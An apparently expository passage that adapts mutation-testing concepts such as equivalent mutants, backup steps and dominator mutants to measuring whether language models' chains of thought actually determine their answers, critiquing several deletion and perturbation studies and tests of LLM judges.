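Schuler and Zeller (2012), in *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants*, estimated how many surviving mutants are equivalent by examining 20 from each of seven Java programs. They counted a mutant as killable only if they could write a test that killed it. Of the 140 survivors, 63 (45%) were equivalent, ranging from 25% to 70% across the programs. Classifying a mutant took them about 14 and a half minutes on average, and the slowest took 130 minutes.

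Only about 7% of all the mutants were equivalent, but the tests had already killed most of the others. Kushigian and colleagues give an example in which 5% of mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 80% of all mutants, so equivalent mutants make up a quarter of the survivors. This share grows as the tests improve, and a perfect test suite would leave only equivalent mutants. In their sample of 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects, they estimated a median of 3% equivalent mutants per project. Labelling took about 5 minutes per mutant, and more than 160 hours in total.

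People also make mistakes when judging whether a mutant is equivalent. Offutt and Pan cite an early experiment in which two programmers classified mutants from four programs correctly about 80% of the time. In 12% of cases they took an equivalent mutant for a killable one, which later testing can correct. In the other 8% they took a killable mutant for an equivalent one, which does more harm because it hides a gap in the tests and raises the mutation score.

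Some operators produce far more equivalent mutants than others. Inserting an absolute value produced 47% of the equivalent mutants in the programs that Offutt and Pan studied. Among the surviving mutants that Schuler and Zeller examined, 44 of the 78 that changed a numerical constant were equivalent, compared with only 2 of the 12 that reversed a condition.

A compiler can find some equivalent mutants automatically. It simplifies a program while translating it into machine code, so two programs that look different can come out identical. In *Trivial Compiler Equivalence*, Papadakis, Jia and colleagues compiled each mutant and compared the result with the compiled original. A match proves that the mutant is equivalent, but equivalent mutants can also fail to match. The method flagged 7.4% of 129,161 mutants from six large C programs as equivalent. It caught about 30% of a separate set of mutants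 that people had already found to be equivalent.

The method works much less well for Java, whose standard compiler does little to simplify code. Kushigian and colleagues estimate that two Java versions of it catch only 3% and 5% of equivalent mutants. Their ten checks for common patterns, including one that works out which values a variable can take, caught about 29% in a tiny fraction of the time.

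Shu and colleagues tested 13 language models on this task in 2026, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Small models trained on half of the examples did best, scoring 87% on Java and 92% on C. GPT-4, prompted without training or examples, scored 54% on Java and 19% on C. Five in six of the C mutants were equivalent, and a model that called nearly all of them different from the original would score about 19%. The trained models had an advantage because their training and test examples came from the same 37 programs, and they may do worse on unfamiliar code. GPT-4 and the other prompted models are far behind current ones, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do if it were only prompted.

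### The entailed-answer test

The answer that a chain of thought entails can take the place of a program's output. An edited chain is then equivalent to the original if it entails the same answer.

To count as equivalent, a program mutant must match the original on every input, but an edited chain has to match on only one question. This makes equivalence easier to check. In Ana's case, it takes one line of arithmetic. Equivalent edits are also more common, because an edit that would matter for other questions may not matter for this one.

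| Edit | Edited opening of the chain | Entailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered factors | "3 × 4 = 12." | 8 |
| Irrelevant sentence | "4 × 3 = 12. The pens are blue." | 8 |
| Wrong number, then a correction | "4 × 3 = 13. No, 4 × 3 = 12." | 8 |
| Wrong number, with only two options | "4 × 3 = 15." | 5, so "under 10" |

All four edits are equivalent, for different reasons. Reordering the factors leaves the product at 12. Applying the same mutation operator to the next step would turn "20 − 12" into "12 − 20", which changes the result from 8 to −8. Researchers therefore have to check each edit separately, because they can't label a whole operator as equivalent or not.

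An irrelevant sentence added to the chain has no bearing on the question, so if the answer changes, something other than the chain's reasoning caused it. Researchers therefore use such edits as controls for noise.

Whether the edit with the corrected number is equivalent depends on who wrote the correction. If the researcher inserts both "4 × 3 = 13" and "No, 4 × 3 = 12", the text as a whole still entails 8, so the edit is equivalent. If the researcher inserts only the first sentence and the model adds the second, the edit is not equivalent, because it entailed 7 before the model corrected it. The self-corrections that Jia and Mu recorded are of this second type, so they belong in the denominator of the score.

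If an edit makes a finished chain contradict itself, as in "4 × 3 = 13. 20 − 12 = 8", the chain doesn't clearly entail one answer, so a researcher can count the edit as uncertain. An edit may also leave the model's answer unchanged because another step supplies the same information, which makes the edited step redundant but doesn't make the edit equivalent.

In the last row, the question asks only whether Ana gets "under 10" or "10 or more" dollars back. Changing 12 to 15 moves the result from 8 to 5, which is still under 10, so the answer won't show whether the model followed the edit. The researcher could ask for the exact amount instead, or change the 12 to 9, which makes the result 11 and the correct answer "10 or more". A weak comparison would also show the change from 8 to 5.

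An equivalent program mutant can never be killed, so engineers need to look for equivalent mutants only among the survivors. A language model, however, may change its answer even when an edited reasoning step, such as "3 × 4 = 12", is equivalent to the original, so equivalent edits can also appear among the kills. Researchers who check only the survivors would remove the equivalent edits that count against dependence on the reasoning and keep those that count in its favour. To avoid this bias, they should classify every edit, preferably before seeing the model's answers.

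### Correcting the score

Let M be the number of mutants, K the number killed and E the number that are equivalent. The raw kill rate is K/M, while Offutt and Pan write the mutation score as K/(M − E). Suppose a researcher makes 100 edits to reasoning chains, 40 of them equivalent, and the answer changes after 30 of the other 60. The raw kill rate is 30/100, or 0.30, but the mutation score is 30/60, or 0.50.

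The correction can reverse a comparison between two operators. In this invented example, the researcher applies each operator 100 times, and no equivalent edit changes the answer:

| Operator | Equivalent edits | Changed answers | Raw rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a number | 10 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Change a word | 50 | 35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The scores show that the answers depend more on the words in the chain than on the numbers. The raw rates suggest the opposite because changing a word often made no difference to what the chain entailed. When it did, the answer usually changed too.

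Researchers often know E only as a range. If it lies between E_min and E_max, then

K/(M − E_min) ≤ score ≤ K/(M − E_max)

In the example of 100 edits with 30 changed answers, two reviewers might agree that 20 edits are equivalent but disagree about another 30. E is then between 20 and 50, and the score is between 30/80 and 30/50, or 0.38 and 0.60. If nobody has checked for equivalence, all 70 survivors might be equivalent, so E could be anywhere from 0 to 70 and the score anywhere from 0.30 to 1. Without that check, a low raw rate is compatible with complete dependence on the chain.

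These limits assume that no equivalent edit changed the answer. If K_E of them did, the researcher has to remove those from the kills as well:

score = (K − K_E)/(M − E)

If 15 of the 30 changed answers came from the 40 equivalent edits, the score is 15/60, or 0.25, which is lower than the raw rate of 0.30. The raw rate is too high whenever equivalent edits change the answer more often than edits do overall.

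### Question edits in a medical audit

In medicine, working out what an edit implies for the answer can require a doctor. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 30 operators to test 14 language models on four sets of medical questions. Seventeen of the operators edit the chain. The other 13 edit the question, which corresponds to a program's input, and the model then writes a new chain.

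Xu and colleagues label four of the 13 question edits "preserving" and the other nine "destructive", meaning that the nine change clinical evidence that should affect a faithful chain. Two of the preserving edits add an irrelevant fact, such as that the patient drinks three cups of coffee a day, and the other two change a time phrase. The destructive edits remove a sentence, change the patient's age or sex, turn "reports" into "does not report", or swap words such as "mild" and "severe".

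If the labels are right, answers should change often after destructive edits and rarely after preserving ones. But for all nine models with a breakdown by type of edit, adding an irrelevant fact changed the answer more often than reversing the severity did. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B, for example, were 26% and 13%. The comparison is rough because only about 14% of the questions contained a severity word to reverse.

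However, the labels don't record whether the correct answer should change. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them neither clinician thought the correct answer had clearly become a different option. A low rate of changed answers could therefore come from a model that read the new evidence and rightly kept its answer, or from one that missed it. Edits of this kind have the same effect on a score as equivalent mutants, though Xu and colleagues do not use the term.

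The 98.5% combines two different judgements, and the clinicians used them differently.

| Effect of the edit on the correct answer | Clinician A (%) | Clinician B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.3 | 61.9 |
| Ambiguous | 10.2 | 38.1 |
| Changed | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Both clinicians chose "no change" for only 60.4% of the questions, so the equivalent share of the sample is between 60.4% and 98.5%, depending on how one counts the ambiguous cases. About a quarter of the questions had an added irrelevant fact, which nobody expected to change the answer. If both clinicians chose "no change" for all of those, they both chose it for only about 47% of the rest. The sample also left out questions with a sentence removed, the edit that changed answers most often.

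This range makes the raw rate almost useless for telling whether models respond to important edits or change their answers without cause. After edits to age, sex, negation and severity, 11 models changed their answers 19.5% of the time. If the clinicians' lower figure applies to these edits and 60.4% were equivalent, the other 39.6% might call for a new answer, and the score could be as high as 19.5/39.6, or 0.49. If the higher figure applies and 98.5% were equivalent, only 1.5% called for a new answer, so nearly all the changes came after edits that gave no good reason for one.

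Some of the changes were plainly errors. When the clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers, they both judged 10 of them harmful to the patient.

### Checking whether the chain mentions the edit

The answer alone couldn't show whether a model had taken the edit into account, so Xu and colleagues also checked whether the new chain reflected it. They searched the chain for the new word or number if the edit changed age, sex or severity, and for any negating phrase if the edit was a negation. They could check only 11 of the 14 models, because they had not stored the chains of the three commercial ones. The results cover 10,615 edited questions.

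| | Answer stayed the same (%) | Answer changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the edit | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Chain did not mention the edit | 72.9 | 16.6 |

They call the 72.9% the chain-decoupling rate. In one example, they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote a chain about the acute form and chose the same drug, acetazolamide. The check resembles weak mutation in software.

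The rate varies widely between models, and the differences don't always reflect how the models treat evidence. BioMistral-7B had the highest rate, 95.9%, but its chains were only around 21 words long, which left little room to mention anything. Meditron-7B had the lowest, 25.6%, mainly because more than half of its answers changed without any mention of the edit.

Word search is a crude way to detect a mention, so one of the researchers labelled 150 chains by hand and kept the 122 clear cases. The search found 97% of the chains that had registered the edit, but only about half of the chains it flagged had registered it. A language model that judged the chains by meaning matched the human labels more closely than the search did, and it put the overall rate at 74.3%. The judge, Qwen2.5-14B, was also one of the models under test. Even so, the two methods make different errors and give nearly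 the same total, so the detection method probably doesn't explain the high rate.

The check still can't show that a model ignored an edit. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might take in the new evidence, decide it makes no difference, and leave it out of the chain. Both of their methods use only the text, so neither would detect this. The clinicians' judgements make it more plausible, because a model has less reason to mention an edit that doesn't affect the correct answer, just as a doctor may not write down a patient's age if they consider it irrelevant.

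Edits to the question also can't show whether the answer depends on the chain. In the mountain sickness example, the model writes about the acute form in its chain, concludes that acetazolamide is correct, and gives that answer, which may depend entirely on the chain. The same could be true if a researcher changed Ana's question from 4 pens to 5 and the model still wrote "4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8" and answered 8. The model would have misread the question but may have followed its own reasoning perfectly, and the chain-decoupling rate would still count it as decoupled.

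### Chain edits in the same audit

To close this gap, Xu and colleagues use two tests that leave the question unchanged. One compares accuracy with and without a chain. For the nine general and medical models they could test this way, the median accuracy was 0.4 percentage points lower with a chain. These models evidently don't need a chain for most of the questions, but they may still use one when it is there, as the LogiQA results of Lanham and colleagues suggest.

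In the other test, the researchers removed the answer from the chain, edited the chain itself and had the model continue. They report the average accuracy after five kinds of edit: cutting the chain in half, deleting a step, changing a number, inserting a neutral sentence and swapping two neighbouring steps. Across all 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. They conclude that the answer does not depend on the chain.

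The clinicians reviewed only question edits, so nobody knows how many of these chain edits were equivalent. The entailed-answer test suggests that most were, since truncating a chain, deleting a step, swapping two steps or adding a neutral sentence usually leaves the entailed answer unchanged. Changing a number could alter that answer, but the rule picks any number in the chain, and as Xu and colleagues describe it, it could turn "Step 2" into "Step 4". Many medical questions, such as the one about mountain sickness, don't involve a calculation. A model that followed its chain closely would therefore also have kept its accuracy after most of these edits.

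Average accuracy also doesn't show how many answers changed. Mistral-7B changed its answer 30% of the time after truncation and 22% of the time after a step was deleted, yet its average accuracy across the five kinds of edit was 1.7 points higher than before.

A more informative edit would insert a false medical claim that supports a different option, for example that acetazolamide makes mountain sickness worse and dexamethasone prevents it. Clinicians could first confirm that the edited chain implies that dexamethasone is the right answer, and the researchers would then count how often the model chooses it. A model that kept its original answer could not be following the edited chain.

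## Steps that back each other up

Suppose Ana's chain ends with a check of the result and has no answer line:

"4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8. Check: 12 + 8 = 20."

A researcher deletes one line of the chain at a time and asks for the answer immediately. The model can copy a number from the chain but can't do the subtraction without writing it out. If the researcher deletes either the subtraction or the check, the model can copy the 8 from the other. Deleting "4 × 3 = 12" does no harm either, because the next line already contains the 12. No single deletion changes the answer. But if the researcher deletes both the subtraction and the check, the 8 disappears from the chain and the model has nothing to copy. Deleting one line at a time therefore can't reveal that the answer depends on the two lines jointly.

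Changing a number can fail in the same way. If the subtraction becomes "20 − 12 = 7", the check still contains an 8. Kang and colleagues had the same problem when an unaltered copy of the number they had changed remained nearby.

### Combining mutations in programs

A first-order mutant contains one mutation, and a higher-order mutant contains two or more. Here is a third-order mutant of the museum program:

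```
def price(age):
    if age > 12: return 10
    return 5
```

This mutant replaces "<" with ">", the 5-dollar price with 10, and the 10-dollar price with 5. Any one of these changes alone would make at least one of the museum's original two tests fail. With all three, the 8-year-old still pays 5 dollars and the 30-year-old still pays 10, so both tests pass, and only a 12-year-old pays the wrong price. In 2009 Jia and Harman introduced the term "subsuming" for higher-order mutants that are harder to kill than the first-order mutants they consist of. They considered such mutants worth looking for because these mutants represent subtle combinations of faults.

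If the coupling effect holds, a thorough test suite will miss few of them. DeMillo and colleagues proposed the effect in 1978 and reported that their tests had killed every one of more than 22,000 higher-order mutants. In 1992 Offutt examined the effect for one class of faults, and all the results supported it. The museum mutant also fits this pattern, because it behaves exactly like the single mutant with "<=". A suite that kills every first-order mutant must include a 12-year-old as a test case, and that case also kills the museum mutant.

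The coupling effect may well hold for reasoning chains. Two edits can cancel each other out, as in "4 × 3 = 13. 21 − 13 = 8", but only if the second exactly offsets the first, which random edits would seldom do. Even so, the effect wouldn't help with Ana's check, because it applies only to tests that kill the single mutants, and here the single mutants survive.

Programs can also contain lines that back each other up, but these distort the score less. If two lines compute the same value and either is enough, deleting one produces an equivalent mutant, which an engineer can ignore. But a researcher who ignores both deletions in Ana's chain loses the evidence that the answer depends on the chain.

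### What single deletions have found

Several studies delete one step at a time, and most find that this rarely changes the answer. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected correct chains from four reasoning models on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. They deleted 11,549 individual steps, and only 205 deletions (1.8%) led to a wrong answer. Basu and Chakraborty tested a wider range of models. They call a chain decorative if it raises accuracy by no more than 20 percentage points and no more than 20% of deletions change the answer. The table adds five of their models to the four described earlier.

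| Study | Model | School math, GSM8K (%) | Competition math (%) | Film reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 8.3 | – |
| Zhai and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 3.0 | 0.1 | – |
| Zhai and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.4 | 0.5 | – |
| Zhai and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 8.9 | 0.2 | – |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8 | – | 14.8 |
| Basu and Chakraborty | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6 | – | 10.8 |
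| Basu and Chakraborty | MiniMax-M2.5 | 28.4 | – | 37.1 |
| Basu and Chakraborty | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 91.3 | – | 39.8 |
| Basu and Chakraborty | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 92.5 | – | 35.6 |

The two studies disagree about the R1-Distill models, which all learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. On the same school math problems, a deletion changed the answer 4.4% of the time in one study and over 90% in the other. The models differ in size, but the procedures probably explain more of the gap. Basu and Chakraborty put the remaining steps into a new prompt and take the last number in the reply as the answer. A reasoning model may start working again and run out of space, in which case the last number would come from the middle of a calculation.

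The low rates have a simpler explanation than decoration, because the end of a finished chain usually reveals the answer. When Zhai and colleagues showed a judge only the last 5% of each QwQ-32B chain, that was always enough to recover the correct answer. Deleting any one earlier step from such a chain could hardly have had an effect. They also describe the deletion results in terms of the judge's answer, so an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, may have read the shortened chains. If so, the results show that a reader can recover the answer from those chains, but not how the original model reached it.

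The medical example that opens Basu and Chakraborty's paper has the same problem. Step 3 of an eleven-step chain leading to a diagnosis reports an abnormal blood count, and they ask whether the model would still choose option B without that step. Claude Opus almost always would, since deletions changed its answer only 1.7% of the time across 486 medical questions. But step 11 names the diagnosis. Their procedure discards sentences shorter than 15 characters, which would remove "Answer: B" but not the sentence with the diagnosis.

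One of Basu and Chakraborty's experiments suggests that backup steps matter a great deal. They wrote short reviews with either a single cue, such as one negative word, or conflicting cues, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. With conflicting cues, the share of deletions that changed the answer rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. They conclude that conflicting cues elicit genuine reasoning. However, a chain about a single cue tends to repeat it. In their example, GPT-5.4 wrote several sentences about a review that called a film "very, very slow", and nearly all of them said that slow is bad. Any of these sentences could replace another, so deleting one could leave the answer unchanged even if the model used them.

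Zhai and colleagues' main result comes from truncating chains rather than deleting single steps. They cut each chain after the first step, the second step and so on, forced the model to answer each time, and recorded the earliest cut that gave the correct answer. On average, the steps after that point made up between 61% and 93% of the chain, depending on the model and question set. In six of the eight combinations, the typical chain needed only its first step. However, they didn't test the models with no steps at all, so in many of these cases the model may have been able to answer from the question alone.

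They also try to prove that such redundancy follows from training that rewards correct answers regardless of length, but their theorem is false as stated. In their model, a problem requires K successful advances, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. They argue that no strategy with a finite average length can be optimal. A strategy that stops as soon as it has made K advances is a counterexample, because it always succeeds and needs only K/p attempts on average. A weaker version of the argument still holds, which is that training without a length penalty does not discourage superfluous checks.

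### A bound on the number of routes

Basu and Chakraborty anticipate the objection that redundancy could explain their low rates. Suppose a chain contains k independent routes to the answer, each sufficient on its own. They reason that deleting one step disrupts at most 1/k of the routes, so the share of deletions that change the answer, which they call necessity, should be at most 1/k. This gives

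k ≤ ⌈1/necessity⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For GPT-5.4 on film reviews, necessity was 0.1%, and they conclude that the model would need at least 1,000 independent routes to judge a review. Since that is absurd, they reject redundancy as an explanation.

The formula sets a maximum for k, but Basu and Chakraborty read it as a minimum. Ana's chain with the check shows the error. It has two routes to the 8, so k = 2, and no single deletion changes the answer, so necessity is 0. As necessity approaches 0, the right-hand side grows without limit, so a maximum permits any number of routes, including two, while a minimum would require Ana's three lines to contain infinitely many.

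The reasoning behind the formula is also flawed. If a chain has two separate routes to the answer and each is sufficient, disrupting one never changes the answer, whereas the formula implies that it would half of the time. Two routes are therefore enough to bring necessity down to 0, and more routes can't lower it further. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would fit a set of chains in which 99 out of 100 have a backup for every step and one in ten deletions changes the answer in the remaining chain. The same flaw undermines the estimate that MiniMax-M2.5, with a necessity of 37% on film reviews, has about three routes.

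None of this shows that GPT-5.4 used its reasoning. A model that ignores its chain completely would also have a necessity near 0. Deleting one step at a time can't distinguish between the two explanations, so the experiment has to alter several steps at once.

### Testing a step while altering the others

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that does this, called the True Thinking Score. In a post about the work on the forum LessWrong, they distinguish two ways a step can contribute. In the AND case, the answer requires both the step and the steps before it, so altering the step alone changes the answer. In the OR case, either the step or the steps before it are enough. A typical example is a step that checks earlier work, which a test that alters only that step would wrongly label as unused.

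The score combines a test for each case. Let s be the step, C the steps before it, and y the model's answer after its full chain. Let s′ and C′ be versions in which each number has moved up or down by 1, 2 or 3. (If the step has no numbers, the researchers delete it instead.) After each version, the model has to answer at once, and P is the probability it gives to y:

necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

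sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The vertical bars around each term remove any minus sign, because a step that pushes the model away from its answer still has an effect. Here are some invented probabilities for the check in Ana's chain:

| | Check intact | Check altered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Earlier steps altered | 0.70 | 0.10 |

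Necessity is 0.02, which makes the check look useless. Sufficiency is 0.60, because the model relies on the check once the subtraction is wrong. The score is 0.31. In mutation testing terms, the second row compares two higher-order mutants that differ in only one step. Both mutants alter every earlier step, so the comparison works no matter how many of those steps back up the check.

Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition math, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored that low, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, the model with the highest average score. A few steps had most of the influence. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition, steps scored around 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

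These figures probably overstate how many steps are decorative, because the model answers immediately after the step under test. Suppose the third line of a 40-line chain works out a number that all the later lines use. If the model has to answer after line 3, it has almost no chance of giving the eventual answer, whether that number is right or altered. Both probabilities are close to 0, so the score is too. The measure works for a step that relies on earlier steps, but it underrates one that affects the answer only through later steps. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average, as we would expect from this weakness.

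A step can also score low because the model can work directly from the question instead of the chain. The researchers can alter every earlier step, but they leave the question unchanged. In one of their examples, the model checks a simplified trigonometric expression. Altering this check changes the model's confidence by less than a billionth, even when the earlier steps are altered too. The model may have ignored the check, or it may have been able to simplify the expression directly from the question.

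Zhao and colleagues tested the score by deleting many steps at once. With Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This is better evidence than single deletions, because steps that scored low only because they backed each other up would have caused errors when deleted together. They then trained a smaller Nemotron model on these shortened chains. Its accuracy on competition math stayed at 88% while the average length fell from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of one third, though the paper reports it as 66%.

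They also checked whether the sufficiency term adds anything. They used the scores to find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates influential steps from decorative ones. They then pushed the activations along that direction to make the model use or ignore an altered step. When they chose the steps by necessity alone, the push changed the answer in 10.0% of cases in one test and 41.6% in the other. With the full score, it changed the answer in 38.0% and 62.5% of cases.

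### The smallest set of steps that is enough

Another approach removes steps until the chain stops working. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, call what remains the core reasoning subsequence. They look for the shortest selection of steps T, in their original order, that satisfies

sufficiency(T) ≥ 0.8 and attainability(T) ≥ 0.8

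Sufficiency has a different meaning here. The model reads only the steps in T and answers five times, and sufficiency is the share of correct answers. Attainability measures how natural the shortened chain looks to the model:

attainability(T) = 1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(full chain)) / (PPL(answer alone) − PPL(full chain))

Perplexity (PPL) is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. The full chain has an attainability of 1, and the answer with no reasoning before it has 0. Without this condition, the search could keep only a single line that states the answer.

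Nikankin and colleagues prepared the chains more carefully than the deletion studies did. They kept only problems that the model got wrong without a chain in at least four of five attempts. They also removed every step that states the answer or is enough by itself to produce it, and cut the chain at the earliest point where the model could answer correctly. A 40-step chain has about a trillion possible subsets of steps, so they couldn't test them all. Instead, they removed one step at a time, restored it if the chain then failed, and stopped when no other step could be removed. They compared three orders of removal on five models, using MATH-500 and HARP, another set of competition problems. The table gives the range of average core sizes as a percentage of the shortened chain.

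| Order of removal | HARP (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Least influential first, measured inside the model | 23.0–28.1 | 18.0–30.8 |
| Random | 24.1–32.1 | 21.8–33.4 |
| Least important first, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7–41.4 | 31.4–42.5 |

So the models could do without roughly 70 to 80% of the steps, as long as the right ones remained. If a chain had only one smallest sufficient set, removing steps in any order should leave that set, apart from some random variation in the sampled answers. Different orders left cores of different sizes, so many chains probably contain several sets of steps that can replace one another.

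An appendix to the same paper describes the clearest case of backup steps. Nikankin and colleagues also altered one step at a time while leaving the rest of the chain intact. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, reworded it, or averaged its internal representation over other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these edits had a meaningful effect, even though the models mostly couldn't solve the problems without a chain. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A researcher who had run only the single-step edits might have concluded that the answers didn't depend on the chains.

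The method would reject Ana's chain. The subtraction and the check each contain the 8, so the preparation would delete both as shortcuts and then judge the chain insufficient. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on HARP, two thirds of the otherwise suitable problems dropped out at this stage. If two interchangeable steps survive the preparation, the order of removal determines which one ends up in the core, so the other's absence doesn't mean it was useless.

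A core also shows only that its steps are enough for the model to answer correctly. The model may have used other steps too when it wrote the original chain, just as someone may check a sum in two ways when one would be enough.

### What it costs to test pairs

The most direct way to find backup steps is to delete each pair of steps in turn. A chain of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a 40-step chain has 780, compared with 40 single deletions. If each step is about 25 tokens, the model processes about 950 tokens of reasoning per run, or roughly 740,000 for all the pairs. At $1 per million tokens, that would cost 74 cents per chain. The True Thinking Score needs four probabilities per step, or at most 160 for the same chain.

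Deleting steps in pairs is inexpensive when chains are short. Basu and Chakraborty run 2n + 3 tests on a chain of n steps, or 15 for a typical six-step chain, at a total cost of 1 to 2 dollars per model and task. A six-step chain has 15 pairs, so testing them all would only have doubled the cost, and it would have tested their assumption about redundancy directly. If deleting pairs changed GPT-5.4's answers as rarely as deleting single steps did, two-route redundancy would be a much less likely explanation.

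Testing steps in pairs fails when a chain has three routes to the answer, because one always remains. Testing every group of three in a 40-step chain takes 9,880 runs. It is often easier to change a result everywhere it appears, which takes one run however many lines repeat it. For Ana, the edited chain would be "4 × 3 = 13. 20 − 13 = 7. Check: 13 + 7 = 20." If the model answers 7, as the edited chain entails, its answer depended on the content of the edited lines, though the test can't show which of them it used.

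## Answer changes that do not show dependence on the reasoning

A changed answer, like an unchanged one, can mislead researchers about whether the model depends on its reasoning. If a researcher alters Ana's chain and the model's answer moves from 8 to 9, the model may have copied the 9 from an altered answer line, or it may sometimes answer 9 even without an edit. A high kill rate can also mean that the edits were easy. Of these problems, software engineers have studied easy mutants the most closely.

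### Mutants that almost every test kills

The museum program contains one comparison, "age < 12". An engineer can replace "<" with any of the five other comparison signs, or make the comparison always true or always false. That gives seven mutants. The table shows which of three tests kills each one.

| Mutant | Age 8 | Age 12 | Age 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "<=" | – | kills | – |
| "!=" (not equal) | – | – | kills |
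| Always false | kills | – | – |
| "==" (equal) | kills | kills | – |
| ">" | kills | – | kills |
| Always true | – | kills | kills |
| ">=" | kills | kills | kills |

Every test in the table that kills the "<=" mutant also kills the "==" mutant, so "<=" subsumes "==". Kurtz, Ammann and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the Validity of Selective Mutation with Dominator Mutants*, also require that at least one test kills the subsuming mutant, since otherwise a mutant that no test kills would subsume all the others. They use the term "dominator" for a mutant that no other mutant subsumes. The museum program's dominators are "<=", "!=" and "always false". Tests that kill these three also kill the other four mutants, so the other four add nothing. Any test kills the ">=" mutant.

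Redundant mutants still count towards the ordinary mutation score. A suite with only the test for age 8 kills four of the seven mutants, a score of 0.57, but only one of the three dominators, a dominator score of 0.33. The gap is wider in an example from Kurtz and colleagues, where one test kills seven of nine killable mutants (0.78) but again only one of three dominators.

In *Establishing Theoretical Minimal Sets of Mutants*, Ammann, Delamaro and Offutt (2014) warned of this inflation and showed how to efficiently reduce a set of mutants to a minimal one for a given set of tests. In *Threats to the validity of mutation-based test assessment*, Papadakis, Henard and colleagues (2016) found that redundant mutants make testing techniques look better at detecting faults than they are. According to Guimaraes et al. (2020), Papadakis and colleagues judged 68% of recent research papers vulnerable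 to this problem.

This objection also applies to the finding that five of Mothra's 22 operators are sufficient, because the 99.5% supporting it is an ordinary mutation score. Kurtz and colleagues rechecked those five operators with dominator scores on a standard collection of small C programs, then tried every small set of operators in another mutation tool. Each selection did poorly on at least some of the programs.

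Dominator scores also have problems. An engineer can't generate only the dominators, because, as *Cerebro* (2021) notes, that requires knowing the subsumption relations before designing any tests. A mutant that is hard to kill also doesn't necessarily resemble a real fault. In *Mutant Quality Indicators*, Papadakis, Titcheu Chekam and Le Traon studied real faults in programs from an online contest and found that only 6% of the mutants were subsuming, meaning that nothing subsumed them except mutants that the same tests kill. Only 17% of those were closely tied to a real fault, in that every test that killed the mutant also exposed the fault.

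The ordinary score may be less misleading than the museum example suggests. Zhang et al. compared several measures of test suites using real faults, and the ordinary and subsuming mutation scores performed best. A mutant that every suite kills raises every suite's score, so it inflates the scores more than it affects which of two suites ranks higher.

### Easy errors in tests of judges

Subsumption carries over most directly to experiments that evaluate language models as judges, because several judges examine the same planted errors, much as several tests run on the same mutants. In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) planted defects in class diagrams, which show a software system's concepts and the relations between them. Eleven operators produced 547 faulty diagrams. Six judges, each a combination of model and prompt, compared every diagram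 with a written description of the system and listed the problems they found.

The judges caught 82.4% of the defects overall. They caught 95.8% of the classes and 97.8% of the attributes from an unrelated subject, but only 62.3% of the missing attributes. Delcourt and colleagues warn that easy defects can make a judge look stronger than it is on subtler ones, and suggest reporting the easy defects separately or leaving them out of repeated experiments. The inflation is modest in their own results, where the average of the eleven operators' detection rates falls from 80.7% to 77.2% without the two easiest operators.

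Judges that report many problems can also score well by chance. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-Codex caught similar shares of the planted defects (86.6% and 87.1%), but human annotators accepted 35.5% of the problems GPT-5-mini reported in unaltered diagrams and 63.7% of those GPT-5.3-Codex reported. The scoring software counted a defect as caught if any reported problem was similar enough in meaning to a description of the defect, so a longer list had more chances to match. Comparing the same description with each judge's list for the unaltered diagram would show how often matches occur by chance.

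Mittal and Arike (2026) ran a control of this kind in *C²-Faith*. They showed three judges a step from a chain of mathematical reasoning, along with the earlier steps, and asked whether the step followed from them. In the main test, all 450 steps were faulty, and all three judges caught the same 79.8% of them. The table also shows each judge's results on the remaining 20.2%.

| Judge | Faulty steps caught (%) | Caught among the 20.2% that at least one judge missed (%) | Sound steps flagged as faulty (%) | Caught minus wrongly flagged |
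|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7 | 14 | 11.4 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 74 | 29.6 | 65.1 |
| o4-mini | 92.0 | 60 | 10.4 | 81.6 |

Mittal and Arike reasonably take the 79.8% as evidence that the edits break the logic. The same figure means that about four fifths of the edits don't distinguish between these judges, because every judge caught them. DeepSeek leads GPT-4.1 by 12 points over all the edits, and by about 60 points over those that at least one judge missed. The 14% on those edits isn't a fair measure of GPT-4.1, though, because its own misses helped select them.

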